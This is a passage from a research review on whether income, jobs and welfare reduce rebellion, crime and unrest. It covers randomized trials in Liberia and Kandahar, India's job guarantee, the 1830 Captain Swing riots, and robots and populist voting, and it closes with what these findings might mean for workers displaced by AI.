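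Nearly half of the fall in the 12 signs came from fewer men talking to a commander, and men might have had innocent reasons for doing that. But the overall effect on recruitment did not weaken when Blattman and Annan left out that question and one about which side the men favored.

The men may also have told interviewers what they thought the charity wanted to hear. If so, they should have reported less anger and more community work, since the classes had encouraged both. They reported no clear change in either, and the classes had never discouraged illegal mining. In a separate exercise in Monrovia, the capital, researchers spent several days with each of 240 similar men and found that their survey answers about theft, drugs and gambling were fairly accurate.

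The program also had no clear effect on the men's views of violence or democracy, or on their ties to former commanders. Their behavior changed without any visible change in their politics, which supports the opportunity-cost theory more than the hope that a better living would make discontented people more loyal to the state.

### Waiting for a payment

About three in ten of the men who completed the training chose to raise pigs or poultry. The charity couldn't supply the animals, so it later told these men to expect about $100 in cash instead, without saying when. They were still waiting at the time of the interviews. The table compares all the men who won a place, including those who didn't attend, with the control group.

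| | Control group average | Effect on men waiting for a payment | Effect on all other men with a place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illicit work, hours a week | 15.6 | −5.0 | −2.3 |
| Growing crops, hours a week | 10.5 | −1.2 | +3.5 |
| All work, hours a week | 49.3 | −5.6 | +2.5 |
| Signs of involvement with recruiters, out of 12 | 0.94 | −0.30 | −0.16 |

The men who were waiting for a payment did not farm more than the control group, and they may have worked less overall, yet they had the largest fall in illicit work. Blattman and Annan attribute this to the risk that men who left their villages to mine or fight might miss the payment. Suppose a man would earn $40 more from a month at a mining camp than from staying at home, but thinks there is an even chance that the charity will bring his $100 while he is away. Leaving would cost him $50 on average, so he stays. Once he has the $100,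 he no longer risks losing it by leaving, so he goes.

A payment of $100 could discourage a man from traveling to the border in the hope of being offered $500 to fight, but it could not outweigh a firm offer.

This is weaker evidence than the main result, because the men chose between animals and crops. The two groups looked similar beforehand, except that those who chose animals had more farming experience. The difference in illicit hours between them could also be due to chance. The last column seems to include men who won a place but never attended. If the program had no effect on them, the reduction among the men in that column who attended would be about 3.5 hours instead of 2.3, much closer to the 5 hours for those waiting. J-PAL's *The Impact of Employment on High-Risk Men in Liberia* nevertheless concludes that continuing incentives may deter crime better than a single transfer. That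 is plausible, but establishing it would require a trial that assigns the promise of a payment by lottery.

### Training and cash in Kandahar

*Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?* (Lyall, Zhou and Imai, 2020) separated the effects of training from those of money during the war in Afghanistan. The study followed 2,597 poor young people in and around Kandahar. Just over a third were women, and half had fled their homes because of the fighting. A lottery gave some participants three or six months of vocational training in subjects such as tailoring and phone repair. A second lottery gave some a single payment of $75, which Lyall and colleagues put at about four months' wages for an unskilled laborer, so some people received both training and money and others received neither.

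It would have been dangerous for people to admit that they supported the Taliban, so the researchers used a spinner that only the respondent could see. One-sixth of the time it told people to answer yes, one-sixth of the time to answer no, and the rest of the time to tell the truth. If a share $p$ of people would truthfully say yes, then

$$\text{share who answer yes} = \frac{1}{6} + \frac{2}{3}\,p$$

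For example, if 30 percent answer yes, the true share is 20 percent, but nobody can tell which people are in it. The questions covered actions such as giving money to the Taliban or reporting insurgents to the government.

Training slightly raised the chance of earning any cash but had no clear effect on support for the Taliban or the government. The payment had a large effect that soon disappeared. Two weeks afterwards, willingness to help the Taliban rather than the government was 9.6 percentage points lower among people who got the money. Eight months afterwards, people who got the money but no training were 10.8 points more willing to help the Taliban than people who got neither. They were also more likely to say that violence against an unfair state was justified.

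People who received both training and cash moved towards the government. Lyall and colleagues report a difference of 16.7 points, which is the gap between the effect of cash on trained people and its effect on untrained people. Most of that gap comes from the untrained people, whom cash moved 10.8 points towards the Taliban. Cash moved trained people only about 6 points towards the government.

Income can't explain the gain, because neither the cash nor the combination made people better off eight months later. Most recipients had quickly spent the money on needs such as rent and food. Lyall and colleagues suggest that receiving both kinds of help convinced people that the government cared about them and was competent enough to obtain foreign aid. Local officials encouraged this view by visiting classes and handing out certificates. The researchers call this explanation speculative because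 it was not in their pre-published plan. Disappointment may explain the reaction to cash alone, which resembles Davies's J-curve on a small scale.

Because of a clerical error, only 1,168 people could enter the trial's lottery for cash, and about a third of all participants missed the final survey. The trial measured what people said they would do, so it can't show whether anyone joined or left the Taliban. It also didn't test the effect of steady work, because the training did not guarantee a job.

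Combining money with something else also worked better in a trial with 999 men involved in crime in Monrovia, though this trial was not meant to improve the government's reputation. Christopher Blattman, Julian Jamison and Margaret Sheridan reported in *Reducing Crime and Violence* (2017) that a $200 grant and a course of behavioral therapy each reduced crime only briefly when given alone. When the grant followed the therapy, crime and violence stayed much lower for at least a year.

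### India's promise of a hundred days' work

India's rural job guarantee affected far more people. It entitled every rural household to 100 days of paid manual work a year at the minimum wage. It started in 200 districts in February 2006, reached another 130 in April 2007 and covered all rural districts from April 2008. The poorest districts got it first, and many of them were also centers of a Maoist insurgency with roughly 15,000 members.

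*(When) Do Antipoverty Programs Reduce Violence?* (Dasgupta, Gawande and Kapur, 2017) used the staggered start to compare changes in violence between districts. It counted violent events reported in local-language newspapers, which cover remote areas better than the English-language press. The guarantee greatly reduced Maoist violence in the long run, but almost only in districts where local government had been capable enough to run it properly. An earlier version of the study found the effect concentrated in one well-run state, Andhra Pradesh. This fits the idea that providing jobs matters more than announcing them. But a capable state government may also have better police, and Andhra Pradesh was known for its specialized anti-Maoist force.

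Thiemo Fetzer used the monsoon to test whether the guarantee worked as insurance. *Can workfare programmes moderate violence?* (Fetzer 2014) found that 1 percent more rain raised farm output by 0.45 percent and reduced participation in the job scheme by 0.46 percent. Violence depended on the rains before the scheme but not afterwards. Harvest wages also stopped falling after a bad monsoon, so the scheme protected people who never worked in it. The published version, *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?* (2020), concludes that conflict stayed lower as a result.

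The usual objection to rainfall studies is that muddy roads also affect fighting. That objection is weaker here because the roads were muddy both before and after the scheme began. A more serious concern is that something else, such as better policing, weakened the link between rainfall and fighting at about the same time.

Khanna and Zimmermann's *Guns and butter?* found that the guarantee increased violence at first. The government gave each state a quota of districts and filled it with the poorest ones. Districts that only just qualified should be much like those that only just missed out, so the paper compares them to estimate the scheme's effect, a method called regression discontinuity. It estimates 368 more violent incidents and 914 more deaths in the year after the scheme began, with the increase concentrated in the first few months. According to the University of Georgia's *India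 Fights Rebels with Jobs Program*, attacks rose by about 70 percent.

India's Home Ministry counted only about 700 deaths a year in the whole conflict at the time, so the estimate of 914 extra deaths is hard to believe. The scheme may still have increased deaths. The police started most of the additional attacks, and most of the victims were insurgents. Khanna and Zimmermann think villagers began giving the police more information because they expected the government to help them. Few villagers could have been reacting to higher incomes, because the scheme was badly run at first and many people never got the work or the full wage.

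These findings can all be correct, since better information could lead to more police raids at first and a weaker insurgency later. But then jobs that kept young men out of the insurgency might have contributed little to the long-run peace. Even Fetzer's result has two possible explanations. Khanna and Zimmermann cite research showing that Maoists killed more civilians after poor rains, perhaps to stop hungry villagers from selling information to the police. A guaranteed wage would reduce the temptation to inform as well as to rebel.

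### Losing a job and turning to crime

Diogo Britto, Paolo Pinotti and Breno Sampaio (2022) studied the opposite change, losing work, in *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil*. They linked employment records to criminal prosecutions and focused on mass layoffs, because a firm that dismisses many people at once is probably not reacting to one worker's behavior. Workers who lost their jobs in these layoffs became 23 percent more likely to commit a crime. Sons who lived with them also committed more crimes, although the sons hadn't lost jobs themselves.

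Brazil denied unemployment benefits to people who had claimed them too recently, so Britto and colleagues could compare workers just on either side of the cutoff. Benefits offset the rise in crime after job loss, but only while they lasted. The workers who received benefits had lost their jobs too, so having nothing to do can't be the main explanation for the rise. The researchers think the main causes were a shortage of money and psychological stress.

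Money may not fully explain why job loss leads to crime in richer countries. Patrick Bennett and Amine Ouazad found in *Job Displacement, Unemployment, and Crime* (2020) that mass layoffs also led to more crime in Denmark, where benefits are much more generous.

An American trial also casts doubt on the idea that work prevents violence by keeping people busy. Sara Heller's *Summer Jobs Reduce Violence Among Disadvantaged Youth* (2014) reports on 1,634 teenagers in Chicago, some of whom won a lottery for an eight-week, part-time job at the minimum wage. Over 16 months, the winners had 43 percent fewer arrests for violent crime than the others, and most of the difference arose after the job had ended. They were no longer working or being paid by then, so they had probably learned something from the job, such as how to deal with a boss or control their temper. If so, jobs can have a lasting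 benefit that a payment wouldn't provide.

### Budget cuts and unrest

The closest large-scale evidence on protest comes from cuts in public spending. In *Austerity and Anarchy* (2020), Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth counted riots, anti-government demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in European countries from 1919 to 2008. Unrest was more common in years when governments cut spending, and larger cuts were followed by more of it. Tax increases had much less effect.

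Recessions might cause unrest by themselves, and governments often cut spending during them, but the link between cuts and unrest remained when Ponticelli and Voth accounted for economic growth. This makes it more likely that cuts cause unrest but doesn't prove it, because a government in political trouble may both cut its budget badly and face protests for other reasons. Their measure also adds events together, so a general strike, which unemployed people can't join, counts as much as a riot.

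The difference between spending cuts and tax increases suggests that it matters who loses. Spending cuts often fall on people who depend on public services, benefits or government jobs. They also take away something people already have, and everyone knows who made the decision. The cuts to unemployment payments that led to the British protests of 1935 fit this description. Blount's laboratory finding that people accept a bad outcome more readily from chance than from someone who gains by it is consistent with this. If parliament cuts benefits for a worker who lost her job to software, she will know whom to blame for the cut, even if she doesn't know whom to blame for the job loss.

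Cuts can also change how people vote without leading them to protest. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), Fetzer found that support for UKIP, a party opposed to the European Union, grew more in the parts of Britain that lost most from welfare cuts after 2010. He estimates that Britain might have voted to stay in the EU without the cuts.

### What recipients of cash do politically

If cuts make people turn against a government, payments might make them support it. In *Government Transfers and Political Support* (2011), Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito found that Uruguayan households just poor enough to receive a monthly payment were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to favor the government than households that just missed out.

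Uganda's government invited groups of young people to propose small businesses and chose 265 of 535 groups by lottery to receive nearly $400 per member. Four years later, the recipients' earnings were 38 percent higher. Blattman, Mathilde Emeriau and Nathan Fiala (2018) found in *Do Anti-Poverty Programs Sway Voters?* that recipients had also become more likely to join, campaign for and vote for the opposition. The researchers suggest that people with their own income no longer had to stay on good terms with the ruling party to get favors.

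Two trials in rich democracies are more relevant to displaced workers there. In 2017 and 2018, Finland gave 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people a basic income of €560 a month, which they kept if they found work. It replaced a benefit of about the same size, so the main change was that it came without conditions. Salomo Hirvonen, Jerome Schafer and Janne Tukiainen found in *Policy Feedback and Voter Turnout* that the basic income raised turnout in local elections by about 3 percentage points. No longer having to prove they were looking for work may have made recipients feel less alienated from the state.

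The American trial involved more money. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (David Broockman and colleagues, 2024) found little or no effect on recipients' political participation or beliefs. The payments came from a private research group and had a fixed end date, so, unlike people receiving a permanent public payment, recipients had no reason to thank the government or organize to defend the program.

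### From recruits to protesters

The evidence that people rebel less when they have more to lose is strongest for men who might fight for pay, like those in the Liberian trial. Blattman and Annan point out that grievances and ideology mattered little in the paid fighting these men were considering, which made the trial a good test of opportunity cost. For the same reason, the trial is a poor guide to political protest in places like Paris or Chicago, where hardly anyone is paid to march.

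The results on crime carry over somewhat better, because the Danish and Chicago studies took place in rich democracies. They suggest that mass displacement would increase theft and violence unless governments replaced lost income, and perhaps somewhat even if they did. But these results may not apply to protest, which depends on other people joining in, while a person can steal alone and in secret. Benefits that keep a worker from stealing might also help her pay for travel to a demonstration.

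Rich democracies could make payments conditional on good behavior so that people have something to lose. This might deter looting, since most people accept that crime should be punished. Taking money from peaceful protesters would be repression, and it would give the opposition an obvious grievance. The Finnish result suggests that even ordinary conditions on payments can discourage people from voting, the main peaceful alternative to unrest.

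The trials also all reached relatively few people, while the economy around them stayed the same. A Liberian who stopped mining could sell vegetables to neighbors who still had money. If millions of people lost their work at once, training would not create enough customers or employers, and the cost of benefits would become a national political dispute. Ponticelli and Voth's evidence is less rigorous than evidence from a trial, but it covers whole countries and measures protest directly. It is good reason to expect generous payments followed by deep cuts to be more dangerous than steady payments the state could afford.

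## Threshing machines and the English riots of 1830 to 1832

The people in these trials and policy changes gained or lost work for reasons that had little to do with machines. The best-studied case of unrest after machines replaced workers is the "Captain Swing" riots, the largest wave of unrest in nineteenth-century England.

After each harvest, farm workers threshed the grain, beating it with a flail (a stick hinged to a longer handle) to separate it from its husks. The job lasted for much of the winter, when farms had little other work to offer. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) estimate that threshing provided up to half of a rural laborer's winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers bought more of them after 1810, as prices fell and the machines became more reliable. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold,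 and a water-driven one about tenfold. Farmers could also have women and boys run the machines for a fraction of a man's wage.

The riots began in Kent in August 1830. Over the next two years or so, more than 3,000 incidents took place in 45 counties. Laborers and village craftsmen burned barns and haystacks, demanded money and higher wages, drove out the officials who ran poor relief, and sent threatening letters signed with the name of the mythical Captain Swing. In the second half of 1830 alone, they attacked 514 threshing machines. Researchers call all of these incidents riots, including fires and letters that could be one person's work.

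Only about one incident in six was an attack on a threshing machine, and some economic historians doubt that machines were a main cause. Joel Mokyr and two colleagues think the role of laborers' fears about machinery "has been greatly exaggerated" (quoted in *Rage against the machines*, a summary for general readers by Caprettini and Voth, 2018). Other explanations for the riots include poor harvests, Irish immigration, anger about poor relief and news of the 1830 revolution in Paris.

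### Finding the machines

Caprettini and Voth tested the role of threshing machines in the riots by comparing 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. Nobody had kept a list of the machines, so they searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements of farms for sale or lease, which often listed the equipment. They added machines recorded in official surveys of farming. They found at least one machine in about 5 percent of parishes.

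Riots occurred in 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded threshing machine and 13.6 percent of those without one. In regressions that account for population density, the share of farm workers and the distance from the first riots, each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots. Attacks on threshing machines made up only about a quarter of this increase, so most of it can't be explained by the fact that people could only break machines in parishes that had them.

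Caprettini and Voth also give winter unemployment as 7.6 percent where machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere. These figures seem to be mislabeled, and to show how many percentage points higher unemployment was in winter than in summer. The paper's summary table puts average winter unemployment at 12.8 percent and the average gap between winter and summer at 5.5 points. Machines apparently widened that gap by about 2 points. The data come from 574 parishes that answered an official survey in 1833 and 1834, after rioters had destroyed hundreds of machines, so the earlier loss of work may have been larger. The survey also doesn't count men who still had some work but earned less.

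### Why the estimates differ so much

The simple regressions could understate or overstate the effect of threshing machines on riots. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Or something else, such as a harsh local landowner, may have led to both machines and riots.

To get around this, Caprettini and Voth used soil as an instrumental variable. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably. British clay soils held water and were hard to work, so farmers on heavy soil tended to grow less wheat and buy fewer machines. Compared with a parish that had no heavy soil, a parish with nothing else had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, the effect of one machine was

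$$\frac{-0.218}{-0.034} \approx 6.4 \text{ riots}$$

A version that also accounts for differences between regions gives 6.6. Both estimates are more than fifteen times as large as those from the simple regressions.

Caprettini and Voth explain the difference partly by farmers' caution and partly by machines missing from their data. The missing machines probably matter more. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes (11 percent) had ever advertised one. If the records include 11 percent of machines everywhere, the recorded difference of 0.034 machines between the two kinds of parish becomes a real difference of 0.034/0.11, or about 0.31. Dividing the difference in riots, 0.218, by 0.31 gives about 0.7 riots per machine. The simple regressions err in the opposite direction and understate the effect, because they treat many parishes that had machines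 as if they had none.

Even 0.7 is probably too high. The data contain about 600 recorded machines, and at 6.4 riots each they would account for some 3,800 riots, more than the 3,000 or so that took place. Adding the missing machines doesn't change this total, since there would be nine times as many machines, each with a ninth of the effect. The margin of error on the 6.4 runs from about 3.2 to 9.5, so the true figure may be near the lower end. Machines may also have had an unusually large effect in the places where soil determined whether farmers bought them. Or soil may have affected riots in some way other than through machines.

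### Whether soil had another route

Heavy soil was not associated with poor relief spending, population density, the kinds of jobs people had or the share of land under cereals. It also had no clear link to unrest before 1830, which Caprettini and Voth measured using 610 cases of arson and 69 attacks on machines they found in older newspapers. When they compared parishes only with others in the same county, the estimate fell to 4.4 riots per recorded machine but remained statistically significant.

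According to the appendix to *Rage against the Machines*, soil's effect on riots through routes other than machines would have to account for 74 to 78 percent of the link between soil and riots before the effect of machines stopped being statistically significant. That makes it unlikely that machines had no effect. But a weaker effect through other routes could still make the estimate much too large. If it accounted for half of the link, the true effect of machines would be 3.2 rather than 6.4.

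The wheat harvest is the most plausible second route from soil to unrest. A bad harvest leaves less grain to thresh, so men in wheat-growing parishes would have lost winter work even if everyone still used flails. Harvests were poor in 1828 and 1829, just before the riots, so the lack of a link between soil and earlier unrest doesn't rule this out. Accounting for unusual weather in 1830 barely changed the results of the simple regressions, but weather is only a rough guide to the size of the wheat crop.

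In their 2018 summary, Caprettini and Voth used a parish's water power as well as its suitability for wheat. Farming areas with more water to drive machines had more riots. This answers the objection that poor harvests caused the unrest better than wheat suitability does, because having more water power does not make wheat harvests fail. However, rivers also attract mills and trade, and the 2020 article relies on soil alone.

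### Towns, commons and poor relief

The link between machines and riots was much stronger in some places than in others.

| Parishes | Extra riots per recorded machine |
| --- | --- |
| Far from an industrial town | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| Closer to an industrial town | 0.17 to 0.18 |
| Much common land enclosed | 0.56 to 0.62 |
| Little common land enclosed | 0.16 to 0.22 |

Caprettini and Voth think that laborers near a growing town could move there instead of rioting, which they describe in Hirschman's terms as choosing "exit" over "voice". The link between threshing machines and riots was weaker near towns, but the average number of riots per parish was the same there as farther away, at about 0.31.

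Enclosure turned common land, where many laborers had kept a cow or a few sheep, into private fields. Families who lost this income depended almost entirely on wages, so losing winter threshing work hurt them more. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive, because the soil method was too imprecise when applied to only half of the parishes at a time.

Poor relief may have had a similar effect. Under the Poor Law, each parish supported its own poor. In the 2018 summary, the link between machines and unrest was weaker in parishes that gave more generous relief. The 2020 article does not repeat this finding, and it has relief data for only 1,251 parishes. People also rioted about relief itself. An 1834 royal commission on the riots attributed 300 of 410 cases to low wages and unemployment, and the other 110 to agitators or beer shops.

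### How the riots spread and ended

News traveled slowly enough in 1830 that researchers can follow the riots from one parish to the next. *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action* (Aidt, Leon and Satchell, 2021) covers 10,335 English parishes over 40 weeks. A parish's soil, poverty and machines hardly changed in that time, so they can't explain why it was calm one week and had a riot the next.

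A riot within 10 kilometers of a parish raised the expected number of riots there the following week by 0.0029, more than half the weekly average of 0.0054. A typical parish had 34 neighbors that close, so on average a riot led to about 0.1 more riots nearby a week later. In the busiest weeks of late 1830, each riot led to more than one other, so riots multiplied. This pattern fits the threshold models of Granovetter and Kuran.

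Fairs helped the riots spread, but coach stops and newspapers did not, which suggests that people mostly heard about the riots face to face. Small acts such as arson and threatening letters spread about twice as readily as those that needed a crowd. Riots spread more easily to parishes that had sent more petitions to Parliament, which Aidt and colleagues take as a sign that local activists helped organize the riots. Because riots spread between parishes, machines may have contributed to riots in neighboring parishes without machines, an effect that a comparison of parishes would miss.

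Local officials had few means of stopping the riots. They relied on volunteers, many of whom sympathized with the rioters and refused to help. A new government took office in November 1830 and arrested some 2,000 people within a month. Arrests reduced later riots in the same parish but not in neighboring ones. By early 1831 the worst was over, partly because of this repression, partly because spring brought more farm work, and partly because small parishes had few targets left. The army also helped to end the riots. Courts passed 252 death sentences. The authorities carried out 19 of them and transported hundreds of other people to Australia.

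The rioters may have got some of what they wanted. *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2017), an earlier version of the study, reports that farmers in the affected areas were slower to adopt new technology for decades afterwards, and that inventors there took out fewer patents. The 2018 summary reports the same pattern, but the 2020 article leaves it out, so this finding is less secure than the main result.

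### The riots and the Reform Act

Before 1832, at most 3 percent of the English population could vote, and farm laborers could not. The Whigs, who had just come to power, wanted to give the vote to more property owners and seats in Parliament to the growing industrial cities. In March 1831 their bill passed the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301. The margin was too narrow to get the bill through the House of Lords, so the Whigs called an election that was in effect a referendum on reform.

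Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies. Constituencies with more riots nearby moved further towards the Whigs and their Radical allies, whose average share of a constituency's seats rose from 43 percent in 1830 to 57 percent in 1831. The riots account for about half of this rise in the simple estimates, and for all of it in estimates that use travel time from Sevenoaks, where Aidt and Franck place the first riots. The later riots did not predict how the same places had voted in 1830, whereas they would have if they had broken out in areas that already favored reform.

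This looks like the response that Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts, in which a frightened elite shares power to prevent a revolution. But the laborers who rioted still had no vote after 1832. The Act raised the electorate only from 2–3 percent to 4–6 percent of the population, and most of the new voters had property and had not taken part in the riots. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters hoped a limited reform would separate radical leaders from the poor.

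Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, rejects this account. He argues that the larger estimates are misleading because the riots' effect varied from place to place and did not rise in proportion to their number. In his view, the historical evidence doesn't support the claims that the riots were decisive or that fear of revolution moved voters. Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023) argue that the Whigs mainly wanted to give Parliament more control over government spending.

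Aidt and Franck's later work also gives less support to the view that fear alone explains reform. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019) examines how members of Parliament voted in March 1831 and finds that peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform played an important role. Some members also had a practical motive, since their counties would gain seats. The Whigs had favored limited reform long before the riots, so violence at most helped them win an election on a plan they already had.

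### The Luddites

The Luddites, textile workers in the Midlands and the north of England, had already attacked machinery between 1811 and 1816. They were mostly skilled craftsmen and were better organized than the farm laborers. In Yorkshire they broke machines that replaced them in finishing woolen cloth, but many of the knitting frames they broke in Nottinghamshire were of a kind that knitters had used for generations. The knitters complained that employers used the frames to make cheap, shoddy stockings and hired untrained people to work them. Trade was also poor and food expensive because of the war with France. The Luddites are therefore a less clear case of displacement than the threshers, even though their name became the usual word for opponents of technology.

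### What carries over to displaced workers today

In the parish survey, threshing machines widened the seasonal gap in unemployment by only about 2 percentage points, yet parishes with a recorded machine were nearly twice as likely to have a riot. Unrest evidently does not require mass unemployment. It may be enough for many people to lose a large part of their income, as happened to the shopkeepers and small farmers who turned to the Nazis.

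Evidence from the riots can't fully separate the effect of lost work from the effect of a wider income gap, because threshing machines took wages from laborers and raised landowners' profits at the same time. The results for towns and common land suggest that losing a livelihood mattered, since the link between the machines and the riots was weaker where people had other ways to make a living. But they don't show whether laborers would have minded their employers' profits if their own wages had stayed the same.

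The timing of the unrest is another reason for caution about the present, because calm in the first years of a new technology is weak evidence that the calm will last. In the appendix to *Rage against the Machines*, parishes with threshing machines had no more unrest than others in the 1800s and 1810s. A link appeared only in the 1820s and grew stronger in 1830, more than forty years after Meikle invented the machine.

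Farm laborers in 1830 also had few peaceful ways to object, because they had no vote and no union, and many lived in extreme poverty. Displaced workers in a modern democracy can support a party that promises to tax or restrict the technology, and most can claim benefits.

Workers who lose their jobs to software also have less to attack than the rioters did. A threshing machine stood in the barn of a farmer whom everyone knew and who profited from it. A few men could wreck it in an evening, and the farmer could then go back to threshing with flails. An accountant replaced by software has no single machine to break, and her old firm might lose its customers if it gave up the software while its competitors kept it. Data centers are visible targets, but destroying one would not bring her job back.

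Caprettini and Voth note that unrest over technological unemployment has been rare. They think this is partly because more recent changes were gradual, affected small groups such as telephone operators, and often created skilled jobs. Threshing machines affected the largest group of workers in most English counties and created hardly any skilled jobs. Like threshing machines, AI could affect a large group of workers and create few skilled jobs. Its effects would probably be less concentrated in particular regions, which might make local uprisings less likely but might also leave displaced workers with no equivalent of the growing industrial towns to move to.

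## Political reactions to robots and AI so far

Unlike the laborers who broke threshing machines in 1830, workers who lost out to industrial robots after 1990 could vote, and researchers have mostly looked for their reaction in election results.

Most of these researchers use counts from the International Federation of Robotics. It defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable machine that can do a variety of tasks, such as welding or packing, without an operator, so the counts exclude software. In *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, Gallego and Kurer (2022) report that more than 70 percent of the robots counted are in the car industry, and warn that studies of robots are in effect case studies of car-making.

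### Robots and the radical right in Europe

Measuring people's exposure to robots by their current jobs can be badly misleading. Suppose a man would once have gone to work at the local car plant, but the plant buys robots and stops hiring, so he delivers parcels instead. That job is hard to automate, so he would count as safe, even though robots kept him from getting a better job.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, therefore estimated what job each person would probably have had before robots spread. Their measure combines the probability $p_o$ that someone of the same age, sex, education and region would have worked in occupation $o$, a score $a_o$ for how easily machines can do that occupation, and the pace $R$ at which the country was adding robots. In outline,

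$$\text{exposure} = \Big(\sum_o p_o\,a_o\Big) \times R$$

For example, a region might have only factory jobs, which score 0.8, and shop jobs, which score 0.4. The part in brackets is then 0.64 for a man with a 60 percent chance of factory work and 0.44 for a woman with a 10 percent chance. Their exposures are 1.28 and 0.88 if the country adds two robots per thousand workers, and zero if it adds none.

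Anelli and colleagues applied this to surveys from 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers work. Average support for these parties in the sample was about 5 percent. If half the voters were at each level of exposure, roughly 3 percent of the less exposed and 7 percent of the more exposed would vote for the radical right. The relative difference is large, but 93 percent of the more exposed group would still vote for another party or not vote at all.

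Dolan (2022), in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, reports that people more exposed to automation were less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with democracy. They also voted somewhat more for the radical left, though this effect was much weaker than the effect on support for the radical right.

The link between exposure to automation and support for the radical right remained when Anelli and colleagues accounted for hostility to immigrants and fear of losing status. This is probably a demanding test, because exposure increases both, as Stanig told Dolan. The measure of exposure raises a more serious doubt. People score high on it if their education, sex and region made them likely to work in factories, and radical-right parties may have become more attractive to such people for other reasons while robots were spreading. Competition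 from Chinese imports, for example, moved voters in the same direction. Stanig doesn't claim that automation is the main explanation for the radical right's success. He suspects that the decline of unions helps explain why the reaction favoured the right, and his team was collecting data to test this.

### Robots and the 2016 US election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether robots helped Donald Trump win in 2016. They measured the exposure of local labor markets instead of individuals:

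$$EI_j = \sum_i l_{ij}\left(\frac{R_{i,2015}}{L_{i,2011}} - \frac{R_{i,2011}}{L_{i,2011}}\right)$$

Here $l_{ij}$ is the share of area $j$'s workers who were in industry $i$ in 2011. The term in brackets is the national increase in robots in that industry, per thousand workers. If carmakers add ten robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any, an area with a fifth of its workers in car plants has an exposure of 2, while an area with a fiftieth has 0.2.

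They then compared exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties. Each additional unit of exposure was associated with a 2.0 percentage point larger swing to Trump. Accounting for demographics, industry, Chinese imports and differences between states reduced this to 0.55 points. Counties at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure differ by about two-thirds of a unit, so their predicted swings differ by 1.3 points before these adjustments and by less than 0.4 after. The average county swung by 5.9 points.

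Frey and colleagues prefer an instrumental-variable estimate of 1.31. It uses each area's mix of industries in 1980, which events after 2011 can't have affected. But towns that made cars in 1980 also went through decades of plant closures, and Trump promised to bring car jobs back from Mexico. The estimate controls for competition from China but not from Mexico. A second instrument, based on robots in European factories, gives an estimate of 6.8 in the strictest version, but with a standard error of 5.9 it is too imprecise to be of much use.

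Frey and colleagues used the 1.31 estimate to calculate how three close states would have voted if exposure to robots had grown 95 percent less. The last column of the table shows their result scaled down to the 0.55 estimate.

| State | Trump's actual margin (points) | Margin with few new robots, using 1.31 | Margin with few new robots, using 0.55 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 0.22 | −3.75 | −1.43 |
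| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | −0.26 | 0.34 |

Hillary Clinton wins the election in the third column, though she takes Pennsylvania by only 0.01 percentage points. In the last column she gains only Michigan and still loses the election. Trump won the three states by fewer than 78,000 votes combined, so almost anything that moved a few votes there could have decided the result. The study is reasonable evidence that places with more robots moved towards Trump, but weak evidence that robots decided the election.

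### Voters who still had jobs

The most consistent finding in Gallego and Kurer's review of many similar studies is that people who lose out to technology vote against the political establishment, especially by supporting the populist radical right. The studies mostly concern routine workers, such as clerks and machine operators, whose tasks follow rules that a computer can carry out.

Kurer found that in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, routine workers who kept their threatened jobs were particularly likely to vote for right-wing populists, while those who became unemployed tended to abstain. A study of western Europe found that automation risk was linked to support for right-wing populists among people who were "just about managing" financially, but not among those who found it difficult to live on their income. The Nazis' strongest supporters had been in a similar position.

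Gallego and Kurer review voting and political opinions, so their article would cover little protest even if there had been plenty. But American and European workers lost a great many factory and office jobs to machines over fifty years, and no wave of unrest comparable to the Captain Swing riots followed.

One reason may be that technology also created winners. Gallego and Kurer found in earlier work that British workers whose industries invested in computers got gradual raises and became more likely to vote for the governing party. In Germany, regions with more robots lost factory jobs but gained more service jobs, often held by people with progressive views. German factories that bought robots tended to keep their existing workers and hire fewer young ones, much as American firms seem to be doing in occupations exposed to AI. If AI eliminated jobs without creating many others, there would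 be fewer winners to defend the status quo.

Generous welfare doesn't seem to have prevented the backlash. Jane Gingrich compared rich countries and found that workers exposed to automation were no less likely to vote for populists where early retirement, public services or job protection were more generous. Gallego and Kurer call hers the only careful comparison of this kind. Her result is compatible with Fetzer's finding that welfare cuts increased support for UKIP in Britain, because people may resent losing a benefit without being grateful for having one. Countries with generous welfare also differ in other ways, including whether they have a strong populist party.

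### What people want when they hear about automation

The evidence is mixed on whether people who think machines threaten their incomes demand more redistribution. In a survey of eight countries, workers who thought a machine might take their job wanted more spending on unemployment benefits, but not on pensions, education or retraining. Several European studies found that such workers were no keener than anyone else on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions.

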